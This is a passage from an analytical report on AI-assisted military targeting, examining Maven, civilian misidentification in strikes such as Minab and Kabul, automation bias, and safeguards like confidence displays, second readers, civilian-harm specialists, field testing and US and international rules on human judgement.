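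To settle the question, researchers would need a list of strikes showing which ones involved Maven and what happened to civilians in each. They could then compare strikes with and without Maven that took place under the same rules, in the same months and against similar targets. The Pentagon presumably holds most of this information, but outsiders would need to check its civilian counts, given how long the Pentagon took to recognise the dead at El Buur.

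### Claims that AI makes targeting more precise

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" and makes the US military better able to win wars responsibly and precisely. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift large amounts of data in seconds and help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Neither Palantir nor Cooper gave figures on civilian harm.

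The claims with numbers are mostly about output. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the war in Iran, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day for all 14 days, they spent 168 hours on about 2,000 targets, or about five minutes on each. Other people presumably reviewed the targets afterwards. But that speed is impressive only if the extra time spent on each target in 2003 didn't affect accuracy.

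Software could still plausibly prevent some misidentifications. Maven detected the shepherd in Manson's example much faster than the analyst did, so a detector might well have marked the child in the Kabul courtyard early enough to delay the strike. It would have helped less in Uruzgan, where the analysts had already reported children and the crew downplayed the reports. In Minab, software could have helped by comparing the target record with a recent satellite image, and Palantir has since added a check on the underlying intelligence. The benefit depends on whether commanders use the software to look for reasons not to strike, but most public claims about it concern finding targets.

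The broad figures don't show an improvement so far. Axadle reports that in the first months of Trump's second term, US air operations killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president in the study. The military's AI was better than ever by then, but the places, targets and rules had also changed, so these figures are no better than the Somalia figures at isolating the effect of AI.

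The military has publicly connected Maven to very few specific strikes. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped find targets for a series of strikes in Iraq, the first such statement about specific strikes. The Iraqi government said that the strikes had hit civilian sites as well as members of its security forces. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Nobody has compared these strikes with similar ones that people planned without the software, so one acknowledged casualty can't show whether the software made them more or less precise.

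## Which safeguards reduce misidentification

The value of a safeguard depends on which error it is meant to catch. The Uruzgan crew received a correct report of two children and weakened it, whereas the planners of the Minab strike started from a record that was already wrong, so a safeguard that would have helped in Uruzgan might have done nothing in Minab. Few safeguards in use or under discussion have much evidence behind them, and most of that evidence comes from laboratories.

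### What the screen shows

The cheapest safeguards are changes to the display. If software labels two objects "rifle", one with a likelihood of 0.41 and the other 0.95, an operator who sees only the word will probably treat both alike. Showing the likelihood could make her check the first object, which would reduce errors of commission, in which an operator acts on a wrong label.

In *Decision Making Using Automated Estimates in the Classification of Novel Stimuli*, researchers taught people to sort unfamiliar shapes into two groups. The participants then classified variations of the shapes while a display showed how likely each one was to belong to each group. They combined this estimate with what they saw, which is encouraging but doesn't show that likelihoods lead to fewer mistakes than plain labels.

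The likelihood shown also has to be accurate. If a detector overstates it in a new valley, the number may do more harm than a bare label, because it looks like a measurement. A track record might work better, such as "62 of the last 100 boxes like this were correct here", though somebody would have to check those 100 boxes first. The experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands supports showing a track record, since people who knew an aid's reliability adjusted to it more sensibly.

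Another measure is to hide the machine's answer until the operator has given hers, so that it can't influence her first opinion. Several experiments on automation bias used this order, including Holbrook's and Kahn and colleagues'. Holbrook's participants still changed more than half of the answers that differed from the robot's, and some people in Kahn and colleagues' experiment still followed wrong advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the machine's answer first, so the practice may still help, but it isn't enough on its own.

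The main benefit of having operators type what they see before the software shows its label may be the record it leaves. If an operator typed "shovel" and changed it to "rifle" after the label appeared, her commander can ask what else she saw between the two entries. If she saw nothing else, the software is the only source for identifying the object as a rifle.

Asking operators to judge a target before they see the software's answer works poorly with detection software, because the software may mark a person the operator hadn't noticed. The software could draw the mark without a label and show the label only after the operator has typed her own. To also catch targets the software fails to mark, she would have to search the whole image before any marks appeared, which takes the longest.

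Displaying the age of the data helps users spot classifications that were once correct but may now be outdated. If 1% of military sites pass into civilian use every year, about 10 entries on a list of 1,000 would be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten. Without a date, the icons on the map would look the same in both cases.

The date on a database entry can mislead planners. If a clerk corrected the spelling of a site's name last week, the entry may show last week's date even though its newest image is ten years old. Planners need to know when someone last checked the entry against the site. Public accounts of the Minab strike don't show which dates the planners saw.

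Naming the source of each item helps prevent double counting. A commander who can see that an analyst's report and a software alert come from the same drone video is less likely to treat them as independent evidence. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of display on people who choose targets.

### Leaving the answer at "unknown"

A crew that can answer "unknown" doesn't have to turn weak evidence into a label. The effect is easy to calculate. As before, let *p* be the probability that a man is hostile, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Let *U* be the cost of leaving the question open, including the extra flying time and the risk of what he might do meanwhile. Calling him hostile is then better than waiting only if

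*p* > 1 − *U* / *F*,

and calling him not hostile is better than waiting only if

*p* < *U* / *M*.

The table uses *F* = 90 and *M* = 10. With only two possible answers, the crew would call him hostile above 90%.

| Cost of waiting | "Not hostile" if *p* is below | "Hostile" if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 94.4% |
| 9 | 90% | 90% |

When the penalty for waiting is low, the crew needs almost 99% certainty to call the man hostile. When the penalty reaches 9, "unknown" is never the best answer, and the crew chooses between the other two. A patrol that expects an ambush raises the penalty for waiting, or makes the crew think it is high. Allowing crews to answer "unknown" may therefore help little when they are most likely to misjudge people.

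Labeling a contact "unknown" protects nobody unless the rules forbid attacks on unknown contacts. USS Gettysburg fired on American jets that appeared on its screens as "unknown". Commanders can also discourage use of the label by treating a long list of unresolved contacts as a sign of poor work.

### Second readers and assigned critics

An independent second reader can catch the first reader's mistakes. Suppose ten of 1,000 people are fighters, and two independent readers each correctly classify 90% of the fighters and 90% of everyone else. Both readers will label about 18 people hostile, and they will disagree about 180, of whom only about two are fighters. If the more senior reader settles every disagreement, the crew will wrongly label many of the non-fighters hostile. "Unknown" is a better default for these cases, although it leaves the crew with 180 people to watch.

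People who review the same footage seldom judge it that independently. In Uruzgan, the analysts agreed with the crew about rifles that didn't exist. They also had doubts that turned out to be correct, but the pilot softened some of these and left out others when relaying them to the ground commander. The analysts' review would have worked better if they had spoken directly to the person making the decision and nobody had been allowed to paraphrase their reports, neither of which requires new technology.

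Commanders can also assign someone to argue against the label, which is meant to counter confirmation bias and deference to rank. A junior analyst may find it easier to contradict a colonel who has ordered them to do so. The critic has to ask what the video would look like if the label were wrong. In Kabul, the critic might have asked how many other men in the city were loading containers into a car that afternoon.

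People can discount the critic's objections because they know the critic has to object. If commanders overrule the critic 99 times out of 100, perhaps correctly, the objections may soon become a formality. The investigations of Uruzgan and Kabul show that nobody was effectively doing this job, but they can't establish that a critic would have changed the outcome. No experiment with drone crews seems to have tested this.

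### Civilian-harm specialists

After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up a staff of specialists in preventing civilian harm. According to the Los Angeles Times, their reviews include mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, assessing whether civilians are present, and developing less risky strike options. The first two steps can reveal a misidentification, while the third reduces the risk to civilians even when the target is correctly identified, for example by moving a strike to an hour when the street is empty.

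Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. No specialist reviewed the school in Minab, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

The workload is one reason to be cautious about what Central Command's original team of ten could have done. If they had checked 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift, they would have had about seven minutes for each. The one person left after the cuts would have had 43 seconds. Planners prepare many targets well before a war, so the team would have had more time than this, but it would probably still have had to choose which targets to examine. It might not have prioritized a site recorded as part of a naval base. Starting with the oldest records, or with sites next to civilian buildings, would have improved its odds of finding a misidentified site.

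In April 2026 the Pentagon updated its targeting doctrine with new material on reducing civilian harm, NDTV reports. By then the Pentagon had few specialists left to apply that material.

### Automatic checks on the target record

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

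Using software to check records is sensible because it addresses the kind of error that led to the strike, but one unnamed person's remark is very weak evidence that it works. "Some anomalies" doesn't specify how many errors the software found or how serious they were. To judge the checks, outsiders would need to know how many records the software examined, how many of its warnings were correct and how many errors it missed.

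The checks could leave more errors in a list if people rely on them too much. Suppose a list contains ten wrong records, and staff would find five without software. If the staff stop looking, two errors remain when the software finds eight, but seven remain when it finds only three. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the strike, so they may be even more inclined to rely on the software to find errors now.

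NDTV reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps. The school in Minab operated openly, so this check might well have caught the error. It would work less well in places that public maps cover poorly, and an enemy could add a fake school to a map to protect a depot, so the software should pass any discrepancy to a person instead of deleting the target. A false warning takes up only some of that person's time, so the threshold for raising one can be low.

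The new doctrine also suggests that AI could corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms. This helps when the platforms observed the place separately. If five databases copied the same outdated entry, comparing them would not reveal the error.

### Testing in the field

Field tests are the main protection against domain shift, and US policy requires them for weapons with autonomous functions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), these weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who take countermeasures, and must be tested again if machine learning or anything else changes how they operate.

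Clark's field test of recognition software used three people, but a convincing test would need far more. If software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3 / *n*. To show that fewer than 1% of civilians trigger a false alarm, they would need to test about 300 civilians without a false alarm, and to show the same for 0.1%, about 3,000. They would also have to repeat the test in each setting, because performance in a desert is weak evidence of performance in snow.

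Frequent updates make field testing harder. Maven was updated more than fifty times in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, or about once every six days. Nobody could run a full field test that often, so the military also has to monitor how the software performs in use.

This probably doesn't always happen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a military AI project. The projects included software that identifies targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, when officials may reasonably not have known yet.

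The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten posts for responsible AI by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, according to GAO findings reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Monitoring also depends on learning which classifications were wrong. After the strike near El Buur in Somalia, the military took a year to admit that it had killed a woman and a child.

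### Training

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did, which is the best available sign that training might reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training was the cause. The academy selects its students, and only 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, in return for a few bonus points in a course. The cadets who completed it may have been more careful than the rest.

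A better experiment would randomly assign half of a class to a course on AI errors and test everyone before the course, after it, and again some months later. The last test would need to use a task where the software is usually right, because that is when people tend to stop checking it.

The content of the course matters too. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that service members need to understand the limitations of AI systems and recognise when they shouldn't leave a decision to a machine. An operator also needs to know how often the model she is using mistakes rocks for people in the valley she is watching. Trainers could show her the software failing about as often as it does in use. Showing her mostly failures might teach her algorithm aversion instead.

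National security staff may soon get more training in AI. In the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump gave officials 120 days to develop and implement a curriculum, which is supposed to cover the technology's limitations as well as its uses.

### American rules on human judgement

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither this version nor the 2012 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

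In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government says that the right level of human judgement differs between weapons and situations. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while a crew watching three men dig often has hours. But a standard this flexible makes it very hard to show that anybody has broken it. The rule also doesn't require manual control. A commander may satisfy it by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own target.

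The directive also has some more concrete requirements. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its display must be easy for trained operators to understand. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defense secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Congress must now be told of any waiver.

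The directive's largest gap for surveillance is that it doesn't cover unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that aren't weapons. An unarmed drone that labels people falls outside it, and software that only recommends targets probably does too. Either can pass a mistaken label to a crew or a missile that has no part in choosing the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This could extend testing and senior review to the stage where the Minab error went unnoticed, but reviewers would then have to deal with software that changes every few days.

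The directive may be about to change. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. It has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days.

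The April targeting doctrine tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

### International rules

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of voluntary commitments that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. It urges states to train the people who use military AI, or who approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons goes a little further, with an instruction, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

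Both texts identify a real problem, but a government could claim to have followed either one by holding a single afternoon lecture. They would be stronger if they required states to measure how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

A binding treaty is still some way off. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, states agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding (Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). All 128 members of the convention have to agree, so any one of them can block a text.

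The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026). This is narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons, and it covers the targets whose allegiance is hardest for sensors to detect.

Such a ban would still leave people exposed to weapons that look for objects. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was most likely looking for propane tanks. A weapon that targets military trucks can also hit a farmer's truck of similar shape. The ban also wouldn't cover a list of names that software produces and an officer approves, because it concerns weapons that select targets by themselves.

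### Whether a person should approve every target

Hehir argues that humans should be clearly responsible for every targeting decision. She says algorithms detect patterns without context, and so fail to recognise things like surrender. A person can also take in last-minute information, such as a child walking into the courtyard, and can refuse to go ahead. Investigators can later ask that person what they knew.

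These benefits depend on how the person reviews the targets. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If software proposes 100 targets, five of them wrong, and an officer approves all 100, the five mistakes go through just as they would have without the officer.

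Armed forces could test whether the people who approve targets catch mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake bombs into the X-rays of real bags. In exercises, a targeting staff could add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers approve most of these files, their approval provides little control. The results might also show how many minutes reviewers need before they start to catch mistakes, which would be more useful than a general promise to keep a human in the loop.

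The opposing argument is that well-tested machines could make fewer mistakes than hurried people, because software doesn't get tired or frightened. In another 2018 paper, the US government said that automatically identifying and selecting targets can help weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. On USS Vincennes, the crew's reports about the Iranian airliner contradicted the computer's correct data.

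No public test has shown that a machine misses fewer fighters and flags fewer civilians than people do under the same conditions. If a machine did, insisting on human judgement would lead to more deaths. The nearest comparison, from the 18th Airborne Corps, concerned tanks, and the soldiers did better than Maven. A fair test would also need reliable information about who was really a fighter, which is missing in most of these cases.

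Reducing identification errors would not be enough to protect civilians. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that a system could reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without checking whether civilians are nearby. A system designed for restraint might strike less often, and would then score worse on a test that counted only the vehicles destroyed.

Machine errors also follow a different pattern from human ones. Suppose hurried reviewers make 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, each for a different reason, while software makes 30, all because it mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks. The software is more accurate overall, but every unit that uses it will keep attacking water tankers until somebody notices. One update might then correct the problem for every unit, whereas no single change would correct all the human mistakes.

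Comparing machines with hurried people also assumes that the hurry is unavoidable. A ship's crew under missile attack has to decide quickly, but much of the rush before the first day of strikes on Iran came from the White House's demand for an overwhelming assault. Commanders could often give reviewers more time to check fixed sites like the one in Minab. They could then reserve automatic selection, if they allow it at all, for targets such as incoming missiles, where the classification depends on a physical signal and waiting is dangerous.
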